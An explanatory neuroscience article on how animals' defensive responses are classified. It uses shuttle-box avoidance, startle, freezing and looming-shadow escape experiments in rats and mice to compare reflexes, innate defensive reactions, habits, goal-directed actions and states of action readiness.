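# Defensive Reflexes, Reactions and Avoidance Actions, and Which of Them a Survival Circuit Needs

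## Survival circuits and the kinds of defensive response

A defensive response is anything an animal does to limit the harm from a threat. Some are inborn, such as flinching, freezing and fleeing. The animal learns others because they have kept harm away before. Two responses that look alike can come from different processes in the brain, so an observer has to find out which process produced a response before drawing conclusions from it. Much of the recent discussion concerns the *survival circuit*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's term for a mechanism that detects one kind of challenge, such as threat, and controls responses that help to meet it.

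### One rat in a shuttle box

The shuttle box, a standard laboratory apparatus, has two compartments with an opening between them and a floor that can deliver an electric shock. In the protocol of *Coping-Style Behavior Identified by a Survey of Parent-of-Origin Effects in the Rat*, each compartment is 25 centimetres square, and a rat has four minutes to explore before 40 trials begin. On each trial, a tone and a small light come on for ten seconds, and then the floor delivers a shock for up to 20 seconds. Crossing to the other compartment during the tone stops the tone and prevents the shock, while crossing during the shock ends it. A one-minute pause follows in either case.

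A hypothetical rat goes through several experiments in such a box. Before any training, a sudden loud noise makes it flinch. The noise is a *stimulus*, an event the animal can detect. The flinch is a *reflex*, a fast and largely hard-wired response of a few muscles, which is stronger when the stimulus is more intense.

The experimenter sounds a tone and then gives the rat a shock. After a few pairings, sometimes only one, the rat freezes when it hears the tone, crouching and stopping all movement except breathing. This is *Pavlovian conditioning*, learning that one stimulus predicts another, so that the first comes to elicit a response. Rats that receive the same tones and shocks at unrelated times hardly freeze to the tone, which rules out that shocks simply make them jumpy about sounds. Psychologists call the tone the conditioned stimulus and the shock the unconditioned stimulus. They usually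 call the freezing a "conditioned response", but Campese, Sears and colleagues (2015), in *The Neural Foundations of Reaction and Action in Aversive Motivation*, point out that this name is a little misleading, because rats already know how to freeze and learn only when to do it.

If the way to the other compartment is open, the rat eventually crosses while the shock is on. This is *escape*, which ends a harm that has already begun. After more trials, the rat starts to cross while only the tone is sounding. This is *avoidance*, which prevents the harm. The more exact term is active avoidance, because avoidance can also be passive. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* defines passive avoidance as preventing harm by withholding a response. Crossing is an *instrumental response*, which means the rat learns it because of its consequences. A consequence *reinforces* a response if it makes that response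 more likely in future. When the consequence is the removal of something unpleasant, the process is negative reinforcement.

Crossing during the tone both stops the tone and prevents the shock. Campese and colleagues hold that either result can reinforce crossing and that the standard procedure makes their contributions hard to separate. According to *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* (2017), the older two-factor theory relies on the fear that the tone arouses and the relief when a response reduces that fear. More recent work often treats the end of the tone as a safety signal, as in the mouse experiments of *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety*.

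Most rats learn the task well. In *Devaluation of response-produced safety signals reveals circuits for goal-directed versus habitual avoidance* (Sears, Andrade and colleagues, 2024), the good avoiders avoided nearly every shock by the fifth session, and they typically crossed about five seconds after the warning began. But *Reducing shock imminence eliminates poor avoidance in rats* (Laughlin, Moloney and colleagues, 2020) reports that roughly a quarter of rats keep freezing and avoid poorly under standard protocols. A frozen rat cannot cross, so the inborn response blocks the learned one. When Laughlin and colleagues delayed the shock by lengthening the warning signal, freezing declined more and every rat learned to avoid.

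Finally, suppose that training goes on for a long time and the experimenter then switches the shock off. The rat still crosses when the tone sounds. This could be a habit, but a rat that crosses purely for safety would also carry on, because it leaves on every trial before it can find out that the shock has gone. Distinguishing the two requires testing whether crossing still depends on its outcome. Sears and colleagues arranged for each crossing to produce a feedback tone, which the rats came to treat as a sign of safety, and later paired that tone with shock in a different chamber. They then tested the rats with the warning signal alone. Moderately trained males crossed much less than before, whereas males with extended training crossed as much as ever. The moderately trained males were performing a *goal-directed action*, which depends on the expected outcome and on how much that outcome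 matters now. Extended training had left the others with a *habit*, which the stimulus elicits whatever the outcome is now worth. The comparison does not carry over to females, because they showed little sign of the feedback tone's new association with shock outside the chamber where they had learned it.

### What LeDoux proposed in 2012

One animal has now produced four kinds of defensive response: a reflex, an inborn pattern, a goal-directed action and a habit. LeDoux (2012), in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, offered a way to relate such responses to one another without first deciding what the animal feels. He described survival circuits as "sensory-motor integrative devices that serve specific adaptive purposes". Each circuit detects information about a particular kind of challenge or opportunity and uses it to control behaviour and bodily adjustments that help resolve the situation.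 Besides defence, his list includes at least energy and nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction.

The detecting side of a defence circuit should respond to predators and to hostile members of the animal's own species, but not to food or a possible mate. A stimulus that activates the circuit is a *trigger*. Some triggers are innate. For example, a rat can recognise a cat from particular chemicals in its odour, without perceiving the whole animal. Other stimuli, like the tone in the shuttle box, become triggers by being paired with an innate trigger. Animals learn some pairings more easily than others, and they associate a taste with later sickness far more readily than with a shock.

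LeDoux defines survival circuits by their function rather than by the responses they produce, mainly because closely related circuits control very different movements. Most mammals run from danger on four legs, but humans run on two, bats fly, and whales swim. Defining the defence circuit by running would imply that bats and whales lack one, although the core circuitry is much the same across mammals. The same animal also defends itself differently in different places. For example, freezing occurs mainly in confined spaces with no way out.

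The same kind of behaviour can also come from different survival circuits, which makes responses harder to classify. In LeDoux's scheme, aggression has no circuit of its own. An animal uses defence circuitry when it attacks to protect itself, reproductive circuitry when it fights a rival over a mate, and feeding circuitry when it kills prey. A bite is therefore poor evidence of which circuit is active unless the observer knows what triggered it and what it achieves.

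Defining circuits by function is difficult because functions are harder to observe than movements, and the definition does not specify how finely to divide them. LeDoux thinks a single unified defence circuit is unlikely, and leaves open whether predators, rivals and poisons each engage a different one. However, the definition can be applied to invertebrates, which have differently built nervous systems but must also avoid being eaten. LeDoux traces the underlying functions back as far as bacteria, which withdraw from harmful chemicals.

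Three things happen, on his account, when a survival circuit becomes active.

- It elicits hard-wired responses, such as freezing, along with supporting changes in the body.
- It makes relevant learned action more likely. The animal learns more readily what helps in this situation and is quicker to do it. If the situation has recurred often, a habit may take the place of goal-directed action.
- It raises arousal generally. Cells deep in the brain release chemicals such as noradrenaline and dopamine over wide areas, and the adrenal glands release hormones that act more slowly and prolong the state. Arousal in turn makes the circuit that caused it more responsive, so that a continuing threat keeps the whole loop running.

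A single trigger, such as the shuttle-box tone, can have many effects. The tone makes an untrained rat freeze. It makes a rat that is already avoiding shocks that come without a signal cross more often, and a rat will learn a new response just to turn the tone off. It also suppresses eating and slows a rat that is pressing a bar for food. LeDoux calls the combined condition of brain and body a *global organismic state*. The list describes what follows from activation in animals that have all of these effects, so it does not establish whether a mechanism that produced only some of them would still count as a survival circuit.

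### Why not a "fear circuit"?

For years LeDoux and others used "fear system" to mean the brain system that detects and responds to threats. In *Coming to terms with fear*, LeDoux (2014) called this a mistake. Most people assume that a fear system produces feelings of fear, so they take a rat's freezing as both a sign and an effect of that feeling. He proposed keeping "fear" for the feeling, calling the system a "defensive survival circuit", and renaming fear conditioning "threat conditioning". He preferred that term to Pavlov's "defensive conditioning" because conditioning changes the meaning of a tone paired with shock, and does not just transfer the shock response to it. The shock makes a rat jump and run, whereas the tone makes it freeze.

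The evidence that defensive responses and feelings of fear can occur separately comes from humans, who can report what they feel. People with damage to the hippocampus, a structure needed for conscious memory of events, may not remember having been conditioned, yet their bodies respond to the conditioned stimulus. People with damage to the amygdala, a cluster of nuclei deep in the temporal lobe that is central to threat conditioning, remember the procedure but do not show the response. Healthy people react physiologically to threatening images that appear too briefly for them to notice, but they report no particular feeling even when experimenters ask them to look for one. One woman who had lost the amygdala on both sides could still feel fear. LeDoux argued that this result surprised journalists and the researchers only because they had assumed that the feeling comes from the amygdala.

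These findings show that a defensive response alone does not establish fear. They do not show that fear never affects behaviour. The experiments with unnoticed threats mostly concern bodily responses, and LeDoux grants that conscious fear can make people act in certain ways. He also does not deny that animals have feelings, but he thinks science cannot settle whether they do. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp disagreed, arguing that similar behaviour is good evidence of similar experience. LeDoux's answer is that nobody can check what another species experiences. That is a fair objection, but it counts equally against anyone who is sure the rat feels nothing.

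Part of the disagreement is only about the word "fear". LeDoux wrote to several researchers who had shaped the study of avoidance, including Robert Rescorla and Michael Fanselow. The four who replied all said they had used the word for something defined by observable events, never for a conscious feeling. LeDoux disagrees with them about the word and its effect on readers, and much less about what happens in the rat.

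LeDoux suggests that a threat can be defined objectively, as a stimulus that elicits defence responses. The new vocabulary becomes circular if a defence response is then defined as whatever a threat elicits. Defining both terms by function avoids this problem, because predators and shocks do harm, and freezing or leaving tends to reduce that harm, whatever we call them.

### Six categories of response

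The idea of a survival circuit explains what different defensive responses have in common, but it does not classify them. LeDoux turned to classification in later work, which he says in the interview *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness* included a 2018 taxonomy of defensive behaviour written with the computational neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw. The taxonomy has six categories. A response is *elicited* if a stimulus triggers it directly, and *emitted* if the stimulus only provides an occasion for it and the animal's motives and expectations also play a part.

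| Category | Elicited or emitted | Instrumental | Goal-directed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Elicited | No | No | A rat flinches at a loud noise |
| Fixed reaction pattern | Elicited | No | No | The rat freezes at a tone that has preceded shock |
| Habit | Elicited | Yes | No | After long training, the rat crosses at the tone whatever crossing now brings |
| Action–outcome behaviour | Emitted | Yes | Yes | The rat crosses because crossing has kept the shock away |
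| Deliberative action, implicit | Emitted | Yes | Yes | An animal plans a new route around a dangerous place, without awareness of planning |
| Deliberative action, explicit | Emitted | Yes | Yes | A walker sees a menacing group on a dark street, feels afraid and decides to go another way |

The last three categories have the same marks but differ in how the animal comes to expect an outcome. In action–outcome behaviour, it has experienced the outcome directly. When it hasn't, it must deliberate, working out the outcome from other knowledge, such as a mental map. For example, someone who has always run from danger but is now trapped against a river may decide to swim, despite never having escaped that way before.

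LeDoux and Daw do not consider conscious fear necessary for the first five categories of response. They give it a role in the sixth, but allow that even there a person may sometimes decide without awareness and cite fear as the reason afterwards.

LeDoux and Daw use "reaction" broadly for any response a stimulus elicits, including reflexes and habits. A *defensive reaction* in the narrower sense is what they call a fixed reaction pattern. This is an innate, coordinated pattern, such as freezing or flight, that a threat triggers.

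The evidence for these categories is uneven. Researchers have traced the pathways for reflexes and freezing over decades of work. In 2018, the case for avoidance habits relied heavily on experiments with food rewards, but the feedback-tone experiment by Sears and colleagues has since supported it more directly, at least in male rats. Deliberative avoidance had also received little study by then, so LeDoux and Daw drew on tasks in which animals and people plan for rewards.

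### The order of questions

The table can be hard to apply because an observer sees only a rat going through an opening, which could be any of several kinds of response listed there. Five questions help narrow down the possibilities. Their order matters because asking whether a response still depends on the value of its consequences makes sense only after establishing that the animal learned it from those consequences.

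1. **How is the response released?** A stimulus may set off a quick movement that grows with its intensity, or it may release a whole coordinated pattern.

2. **Does a state of readiness lie behind it?** The psychologist Nico Frijda used *action readiness* for a state of being set to change one's relation to something, which several different acts could fulfil. LeDoux and Daw have no category for this, but it matters whether the rat is set to get away from the tone by any available means or is only producing one fixed movement.

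3. **Did consequences teach it?** Rats flee from danger without any lessons, and crossing a box looks a good deal like fleeing. Rats also learn to avoid shock by running more easily than by pressing a lever, which some researchers have taken as a sign that avoidance is an inborn response under a new trigger. That crossing prevents shock does not prove that the rat crosses for that reason.

4. **Does it still track the value of those consequences?** If so, it is goal-directed; if not, it is a habit.

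5. **What mechanism produces it?** Behaviour may leave this open, and then the evidence has to come from inside the animal. Campese and colleagues describe experiments in which damage to the lateral or basal nucleus of a rat's amygdala impaired avoidance in the shuttle box, while damage to the central nucleus, on which freezing to the tone depends, left avoidance intact. In rats that had been freezing too much to avoid, destroying the central nucleus brought normal crossing back.

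## Is it a reflex or a defensive reaction?

LeDoux and Daw distinguish defensive reactions, such as freezing, from reflexes, such as flinching. A defensive reaction starts later, usually involves more muscles in a more complex pattern, and depends less directly on the intensity of the stimulus. The surroundings and the distance of the threat affect which reaction occurs. Reflexes and defensive reactions are both inborn, and a stimulus elicits both directly, so neither property distinguishes them.

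### Four working criteria

Speed of onset is the easiest criterion to measure. A rat's muscles respond to a loud noise within 6 to 10 milliseconds, whereas a mouse takes about 200 milliseconds to start running from a shadow overhead. Signals need time to pass from one nerve cell to the next, so a response that begins within 10 milliseconds can have gone through only a few cells in a row. A slow response is weaker evidence of a long pathway, because the animal may have been slow to notice the stimulus.

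The number of muscles involved is a less reliable test. It works for a blink, or for a leg that jerks away from a sharp object. But *Origin and function of short-latency inputs to the neural substrates underlying the acoustic startle reflex* describes startle, the flinch at a sudden noise, as a rapid activation of one muscle after another along the length of the body, so counting muscles would wrongly group it with freezing and flight. A more useful test is whether the movement needs continuing coordination. A flinch is over almost at once, but a fleeing mouse has to steer, keep running and stop in the right place.

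To apply the third criterion, the observer varies the intensity of the stimulus and measures the size of the response. *Neonatal lesions of orbital frontal areas 11/13 in monkeys alter goal-directed behavior* includes such a test in four control monkeys, whose average startle rose from 0.48 units at 95 decibels to 2.47 at 120. But the average dipped between 110 and 115 decibels, and one monkey startled only slightly more at the loudest noise than at the quietest. So a single comparison of two intensities in one animal could easily have missed the trend.

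A defensive reaction can also look graded when it is not. Suppose every mouse either flees at full speed or stays put, and some mice need a darker shadow than others before they flee. As the shadow darkens, more mice flee and the group's average speed rises smoothly, although the mice that flee run no faster than before. An observer can avoid this error by comparing the size of the response only across trials in which it occurred.

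The fourth criterion is whether context selects among whole patterns of behavior. If the same stimulus produces freezing in a closed box and running in a box with an exit, the animal has at least two defensive reactions, and context affects which one occurs. Context can change a reflex too, but typically by making the flinch larger or smaller.

### Startle, and how a learned threat strengthens it

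The pathway for startle is short. The cochlear nerve carries signals from the inner ear to the cochlear nucleus, the first relay for sound in the brainstem. The signals then pass to the pontine reticular nucleus, also in the brainstem, whose cells excite the motor neurons for the face, neck, back and legs. *Prepulse Inhibition of the Auditory Startle Reflex Assessment as a Hallmark of Brainstem Sensorimotor Gating Mechanisms* reports that in the rat, the first relay cells fire about 2.2 milliseconds after the sound, the giant cells of the pontine reticular nucleus fire after 5.2, and the muscles respond after 6 to 10. The flinch stiffens the neck and back, which an animal cannot see and a predator may bite.

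This pathway does not include the amygdala, but a learned threat can make the flinch stronger. In experiments on *fear-potentiated startle*, the experimenter trains a rat by pairing a light with shock, and later plays loud noises with the light on or off. The light has almost no effect on startle before training, but afterward the rat flinches harder when the light is on. The difference in startle between trials with and without the light measures the effect of the learned threat.

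Hitchcock and Davis (1986) found that damage to the amygdala removed this difference, but damage to the red nucleus or to the tracts that connect the cerebellum did not. The rats with amygdala damage could still flinch harder when the noise was louder or when they were given strychnine, a drug that increases startle. The damage had therefore left the reflex working and removed only the effect of the learned threat on it.

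Drugs can also separate the two. Davis (1998) reports that diazepam and buspirone, which reduce fear in people, block the increase in startle when the light is present but, at suitable doses, do not consistently change startle without it. Davis's later overview, *Neural Systems Involved in Fear and Anxiety Measured With Fear-Potentiated Startle*, traces how the learned threat affects startle. Signals about the light and the shock reach the basolateral amygdala, which connects to the central and medial nuclei, and these connect indirectly to the startle pathway in the brainstem.

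The experiment is important for classification because a reflex and the brain's response to a threat both contribute to one movement. The flinch is still a reflex when the light is on, since training has changed what strengthens it but not the movement or its original trigger. But its extra strength is evidence that the rat's brain has registered a threat, so an observer who correctly identifies a reflex cannot conclude that the defence circuit is inactive. A stronger flinch does not always show learning, however. Davis also describes rats that startled more after a bright light had been on for 5 to 20 minutes, an effect that needs no pairing with shock. To attribute an increase to learning, the experimenter needs a comparison with animals for which the light never predicted anything.

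### Two pathways to freezing

Freezing depends on longer pathways, which end in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region connected to the motor systems for innate defensive behaviour. These pathways differ for innate and learned threats.

For innate threats, the sight or sound of a predator reaches the lateral nucleus of the amygdala and then the accessory basal nucleus. The smell of a predator reaches the medial nucleus. Both the accessory basal and medial nuclei connect to the ventromedial hypothalamus, which sends signals to the periaqueductal grey.

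A learned threat, such as a tone that has preceded shock, also acts through the lateral nucleus. During conditioning, signals for the tone and the shock reach the same cells there, and the connections that carry the tone signal become stronger. Afterwards the tone can excite the central nucleus, which acts on the periaqueductal grey and makes the rat freeze. Other outputs of the central nucleus change heart rate and hormone levels, and others reach the startle pathway, so the same tone can also make the rat flinch harder at a bang.

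A rat that freezes at a cat's odour and a rat that freezes at a tone may therefore look identical even though partly different circuits control them, so damage that abolishes one response need not abolish the other. However, activating the last stage seems to be enough to produce the whole pattern. *Cerebellar modulation of synaptic input to freezing-related neurons in the periaqueductal gray* reports that mice reliably froze when experimenters used light to activate one type of cell in the lower, outer part of the periaqueductal grey. This is good evidence that the pattern is ready-made, because the experimenters neither presented a threat nor directed individual muscles.

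### How the response changes as danger approaches

Michael Fanselow and Laurie Lester proposed in 1988 that an animal's defences depend on *threat imminence*, roughly how close the animal is in space and time to being caught. *The ecology of human fear* (Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues, 2015) describes a scheme with four phases.

| Phase | Situation | Typical response in rodents |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | The animal is in a safe place, such as its nest | Ordinary activity |
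| Pre-encounter | It is out foraging where predators may appear, but has detected none | Greater vigilance and arousal |
| Post-encounter | It has detected a predator that is not yet pursuing it | Freezing |
| Circa-strike | The predator is attacking or about to attack | Flight, or fighting at close quarters |

A rat in a box far from a cat freezes, or flees if it has a way out. When the box is closer, the same rat flees vigorously or fights. In Mobbs and colleagues' model, the animal first orients to a possible threat, and may then ignore it or keep watching it while looking for safety. Each response suits its phase of the encounter. A still animal is harder to see and can keep gathering information, but staying still is of little use once the predator has begun to strike.

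The available time also limits how much an animal can work out. In *Space, Time, and Fear*, Mobbs, Headley and colleagues (2020) argue that near or surprising threats trigger a small set of quick responses, with little or no prediction of their consequences, while distant threats leave time for planning. They add that animals often combine the two kinds of computation, and can use periods of safety to prepare the quick responses they will need later. Distance therefore affects which kind of response is likely, but an observer can't identify the response from distance alone.

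Fanselow (2018) gives conscious fear a larger role in defensive behaviour than LeDoux does. In his account, fear can fill consciousness so completely that only responses shaped by evolution remain available, and anxiety, fear and panic correspond to different levels of threat. Someone can accept the phases without this explanation, because they concern the situation and the behaviour.

They are harder to apply to laboratory tones. A rat in a shuttle box freezes at the tone and runs when the shock arrives, which fits the scheme well, but a tone does not come closer as a cat does. *PAG-dependent defensive strategy selection* (2026) cautions that changing a conditioned tone alters how noticeable it is, and perhaps how threatening it seems, without directly changing the imminence of any natural danger. It would also be circular to infer that a threat is imminent because the rat ran, and then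 explain the running by the imminence.

### Flight from a looming shadow

Experimenters can simulate an approaching threat with a looming shadow, a dark disc that expands on a screen above the animal like a diving bird of prey. Untrained laboratory mice usually run for shelter or freeze when they see one.

In *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, Vale, Evans and Branco (2017) put mice in a circular arena with 20 holes, only one of which led to an underground shelter. After the mice had explored for seven minutes, the disc appeared either directly above them or between them and the shelter. The mice began to flee after 202 milliseconds on average and ran almost straight to the shelter in both cases, even when this took them towards the disc. They turned their heads towards the shelter before they ran, and on 91.5% of trials they turned the shorter way round.

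The mice ran to a place they remembered. When the experimenters rotated the outer ring of the arena, along with the shelter and the cues around it, the mice ran to where the shelter had been. They could learn the shelter's position in a single visit as short as 18 seconds. Safety also suppressed flight. A threatening sound made them flee on every trial in the open but on only 6% of trials inside a shelter, where the sound was almost as loud.

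With the shelter closed, a slowly expanding disc now made the mice freeze on 95% of trials and flee on 5%. Five minutes after the experimenters reopened the hole, the mice were fleeing to it again. By the criterion of context, this is a clear case of selection between defensive reactions. It also shows that the visual stimulus alone does not determine the response.

Vale and colleagues call escape a goal-directed action because the mice aim for safety. The stricter sense of the term also requires the animal to have learned the response from its consequences, and these mice had not. They had learned where the shelter was by exploring before any threat appeared. Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022), in *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, found that mice also choose well between routes the first time they flee. After about ten minutes in a new arena,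 they preferred short routes that led more directly towards the shelter. Inborn flight to a learned destination describes both results better.

The circuit that determines where a mouse flees may be separate from the one that makes it run. *Hippocampal-hypothalamic circuit controls context-dependent innate defensive responses* used a similar arena and found that blocking a pathway from the hippocampus to the hypothalamus impaired flight to the shelter. The mice had found the shelter as often as control mice beforehand, so the impairment was not due to fewer chances to learn where it was.

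### A threshold for escape

If flight is a pattern that a threat releases, it should start at some level of threat. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, looked for this level in two closely related species of deer mouse. *Peromyscus maniculatus* lives in dense vegetation and *Peromyscus polionotus* in open fields. All the animals were born in the laboratory, and each saw a disc loom five times at a given contrast with the background.

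At the lowest contrast, 32%, most mice of both species froze. At 72%, 24 of 25 *maniculatus* fled but only 6 of 28 *polionotus* did. At full contrast, 25 of 27 *maniculatus* and 22 of 32 *polionotus* fled. Both species move from freezing to flight as the threat grows, but *maniculatus* does so at about half the intensity that *polionotus* requires. A threatening sound produced the same difference between them. Recordings from the first visual area of the midbrain showed similar sensitivity to contrast in both species, so the difference probably arises after detection.

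Baier and colleagues traced the difference between the two species' escapes to the dorsal, or upper, part of the periaqueductal grey. Activating cells there made *maniculatus* speed up, but not *polionotus*. Suppressing the region in *maniculatus* made it start its escapes about as late as *polionotus* does.

Experimenters can also change the threshold in a single animal. Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, studied cells in this region that fire steadily and inhibit the cells that start an escape. Activating the inhibitory cells when a threat appeared reduced the probability of escape from 0.88 to 0.13. Silencing them during a faint threat raised it from 0.28 to 0.78. Once a mouse was running, activating them often made it stop short of the shelter, and silencing them often made it overshoot.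 So the same cells affect both whether escape starts and how long it lasts.

More recent recordings suggest that a mouse escapes when the number of active cells in its dorsal periaqueductal grey crosses the threshold. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Primed to fire* (2026) describes work in which mice explored a lightweight platform floating on an air table, so that an electrode could stay inside a single cell while the animal escaped. Cells in this region were silent during exploration but needed very little input to fire, and some fired at a threat even when the mouse did not flee. When the researchers recorded hundreds of cells at once, the number of active cells predicted escape, but how strongly individual cells fired did not. The response was the same for threatening sights and sounds.

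These results make a threshold on the total threat signal plausible, but the evidence that the signal builds up over time is less direct. Among the *polionotus* that eventually fled at full contrast, 73% had frozen first. Gradual build-up would produce this pattern, but so could a second decision. Repeated threats also leave some cells in the dorsal periaqueductal grey closer to firing for several minutes, so the next threat needs to add less signal. *Presynaptic temporal dynamics flexibly set input weights in the mouse escape circuit* (2026) complicates the idea that inputs are simply added together, because the weight of each input depends mainly on the timing of its signals. How the brain sets the threshold is still unknown.

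Stempel and colleagues note that the excitatory cells in this region affect the vigour of an escape as well as its start. A mouse can therefore need a certain level of threat before it runs and still run faster when the threat is greater. Flight is then not all-or-none in every respect, and intensity separates reflexes from reactions less cleanly than the criterion suggests.

### How fixed is a fixed reaction?

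Barrett and Finlay (2018), in *Concepts, goals and the control of survival-related behaviors*, argue that even the fastest defensive responses are too flexible to be called "reflexes" or "fixed reactions". Their main example is the larval zebrafish, which has almost no experience. When something looms at it, the fish can bend into a C shape and flip away in under 24 milliseconds. If it has another 50 milliseconds, the large neurons behind this flip contribute less and less, and the direction of escape becomes harder to predict. With up to 200 milliseconds, hiding places can affect where it goes, and the computation extends throughout the brain. Predators exploit predictable prey, so a fish with only one way of escaping would not survive for long.

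The fish's flip shows that not every fast response is a reflex. Even the quickest flip depends on information from several senses and takes the fish away from the approaching object. A short delay limits how long the pathway can be, but it may still combine several kinds of information.

Barrett and Finlay also argue that laboratory conditions make defence look rigid. A rodent alone in a featureless box has few options, so it tends to respond in the same way each time. Vale and colleagues' results support this criticism. If their mice had been tested only with the shelter closed, they would have seemed simply to freeze at shadows, because their other responses appeared only when the shelter was open.

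Barrett and Finlay's deepest objection concerns how brains produce movement. An animal can run between two places along many paths and with many combinations of muscles, depending on the ground and its own condition. They infer that the brain assembles each defensive movement to suit the situation, and that many different sets of neurons can produce the same behaviour. They make only a partial exception for startle, because they think intentions influence it less.

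Defenders of the category can reply that the pattern may be innate even if its trigger, timing and direction vary. Conditioning gives freezing a new trigger, inhibition in the midbrain changes when flight starts, and memory changes where a mouse runs, but the animal does not learn to freeze or run in any of these cases. Vale and colleagues similarly hold that these behaviours rest on inborn links between stimulus and response and also draw on a rapidly updated model of the surroundings. The deer mice strengthen the case, because two species raised in the laboratory differed in ways that suited habitats they had never lived in.

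The reply is convincing about "innate" but much less so about "fixed". LeDoux and Daw's category is defensible if it means a set of inborn patterns that circumstances select and adjust, but not if it means that a given stimulus produces a given movement through one dedicated circuit. The deer mice partly support Barrett and Finlay on this point. *Polionotus* does flee when the threat is strong enough, but activity in its dorsal periaqueductal grey has little relation to its movement, even during escape. Two sister species can apparently flee in much the same way even though the same brain region contributes differently in each.

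### Misreading an escape, or its absence

An animal that does not flee may still have detected the threat. It may be freezing, already somewhere safe, or slow to run. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, a disc overhead made mice escape on 75% of trials, typically after 0.45 seconds. A disc on a screen beside them made them escape on 53% of trials, typically after 1.79 seconds, and many of these mice seemed to slow down before they ran. An observer who stopped watching after one second would have missed most of the escapes from the disc at the side and might have concluded that mice ignore threats at ground level.

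The effect of context also varies between species. Laboratory mice tend to freeze when they know of no shelter, but 17 of 23 *maniculatus* fled in an arena without one. A test that identifies flight by its dependence on shelter would therefore work for laboratory mice but fail for *maniculatus*.

An animal can learn to stop making a response that it never had to learn. Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues (2022), in *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, found that mice quickly learn that a looming shadow is harmless and then suppress their escapes. *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses to a visual looming stimulus* (2025) likewise reports that learning can remove the response and later restore it, and that this depends on the hippocampus. Freezing at a conditioned tone also fades when the shocks stop. Since both learned and unlearned triggers can lose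 their effect, an observer needs to know how the animal responded the first time to tell which kind of trigger it was.

Changing how often an animal flees by manipulating a brain region does not show that the region produces the pattern of flight. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior by the ventral lateral geniculate nucleus* found that activating inhibitory cells in a visual region of the thalamus reduced escapes from 100% to none, and the mice did not freeze instead. When the shadow was faint, silencing those cells raised escapes from about 23% to 52%. *Dorsal Raphe VIP Neurons Are Critical for Survival‐Oriented Vigilance* (2026) reports that mice that had lost one type of brainstem cell escaped on 40% of trials, compared with 74% in control mice. Either manipulation could change how threatening the shadow seems, or how ready the animal is to respond, without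 affecting the circuits that produce running. Producing the whole pattern by stimulating a region, without any threat, is stronger evidence that the region controls it, as when stimulating cells in the periaqueductal grey made mice freeze.

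## Is there a state of readiness behind the response?

Mice that saw a looming shadow froze when their shelter was closed and ran when it was open. The surroundings may have selected one of two inborn patterns. Alternatively, the shadow may have produced what Frijda called action readiness, so that the mouse was set to get out of danger and the surroundings affected only how it did so. The difference shows when a response fails, because an animal set to reach safety may try something else, whereas one producing a fixed movement can only repeat it or stop.

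### From event to act

Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld (2014), in *Impulsive action*, describe how this state arises and leads to *impulsive action*, which is purposeful but happens without deliberation. It starts with *appraisal*, a judgement of what an event means for the agent, which takes a fraction of a second and mostly happens outside awareness. The main judgement is whether the event helps or harms a *concern*, which is anything the agent cares about, from staying alive to self-esteem. An event that affects no concern produces no readiness. Appraisal also covers how well the agent can cope and which actions the surroundings allow.

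The appraisal produces a readiness to change, maintain or end the agent's relation to the event. For a threat, that relation includes how near the danger is and whether anything blocks it. Frijda and colleagues think this readiness consists of preparation, not a mental picture of a better situation. Attention turns to the object, the body prepares, and the brain partly activates the relevant skills without yet starting a movement.

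The agent then performs an act that serves the aim. A frightened person might run away, hide behind a barrier or throw an obstacle in the pursuer's way. These acts look different, but they all make it harder for the danger to reach the person. According to *Impulsive action and motivation* (2010), the act must match the aim, be possible in the situation and belong to the agent's repertoire. The 2014 account also allows for improvisation, as when an angry person in a street riot throws a nearby bicycle at a police van. Sometimes the readiness leads to no act.

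A reflex has no state of readiness between the stimulus and the response. When an insect flies at the eye, the eyelid closes, and no other action would count as the same response. A planned action starts from a goal that the agent has in mind, such as getting home by a safer street. An impulsive action needs no explicit goal because the event in front of the agent guides what the agent does. Someone who sees a child fall into the water may jump in without first forming the intention to rescue the child.

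The line between impulsive and planned action is less sharp than these examples suggest. Frijda and colleagues also argue that the brain predicts what an act will feel and look like, and uses the prediction to select and adjust the movement. In their view, then, impulsive action involves no deliberation or conscious goal, but it can involve some representation of an outcome.

### Signs of readiness

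Frijda's term *control precedence* describes how a state of readiness tends to take priority over other activity, persist until it is complete, and resume after an interruption. For example, someone may go on reproaching an opponent who has already apologised. Attention also narrows, so that the person notices what fits the current aim and overlooks the rest. When people rate these features for a past emotional incident, their ratings correlate with how intense they say the emotion was. This evidence relies on memory and self-report, so it cannot be collected from animals. Behavioural signs can be used more widely, but each has another possible explanation.

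| Sign | How to look for it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable acts | Block the usual response and see whether the animal does something else that has the same effect | The animal has a separate inborn response for each situation |
| Interruption | Present the threat while the animal is eating or working for food | Freezing makes the other activity physically impossible |
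| Persistence | See whether the response lasts until the animal is safe | The threat is still present and keeps eliciting the response |
| Resumption | Stop the response partway, then let the animal continue | The threat elicits the response afresh |

Removing the threatening stimulus before the animal reaches safety helps with the last two. If the animal still heads for safety, the stimulus cannot be eliciting each step, but the movement may simply run to completion once started. Interrupting the animal as well would help to rule that out.

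Interchangeable acts are the most informative sign of a state of readiness. Frijda and colleagues say that observers infer a motive when they see different acts serve the same function. The inference is stronger when the substitute act is new. A mouse that freezes in a closed arena and runs in an open one could have a ready-made response to each situation. That explanation would be less convincing for a rat that finds its usual exit blocked and pushes an object between itself and the danger, particularly if it had never done so before. The shuttle-box tone is weaker evidence. It makes one rat freeze and leads another to learn a new response that turns the tone off, but the rats had different training, so these effects do not show one animal switching between means to the same end.

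An animal that does nothing is especially hard to interpret. It may be freezing, or it may be in two states of readiness at once, because an animal both drawn to a place and repelled by it can stop halfway. It may also have no readiness to act, like the novice badminton player in an example from Frijda and colleagues, who stands "frozen" before a shot that an expert would return without thinking. Removing the attraction should make an animal in conflict retreat but have little effect on one that is freezing at a threat. In people, readiness can be even harder to see, because it may be no more than a slight backward tilt of the head or an urge that only the person feels.

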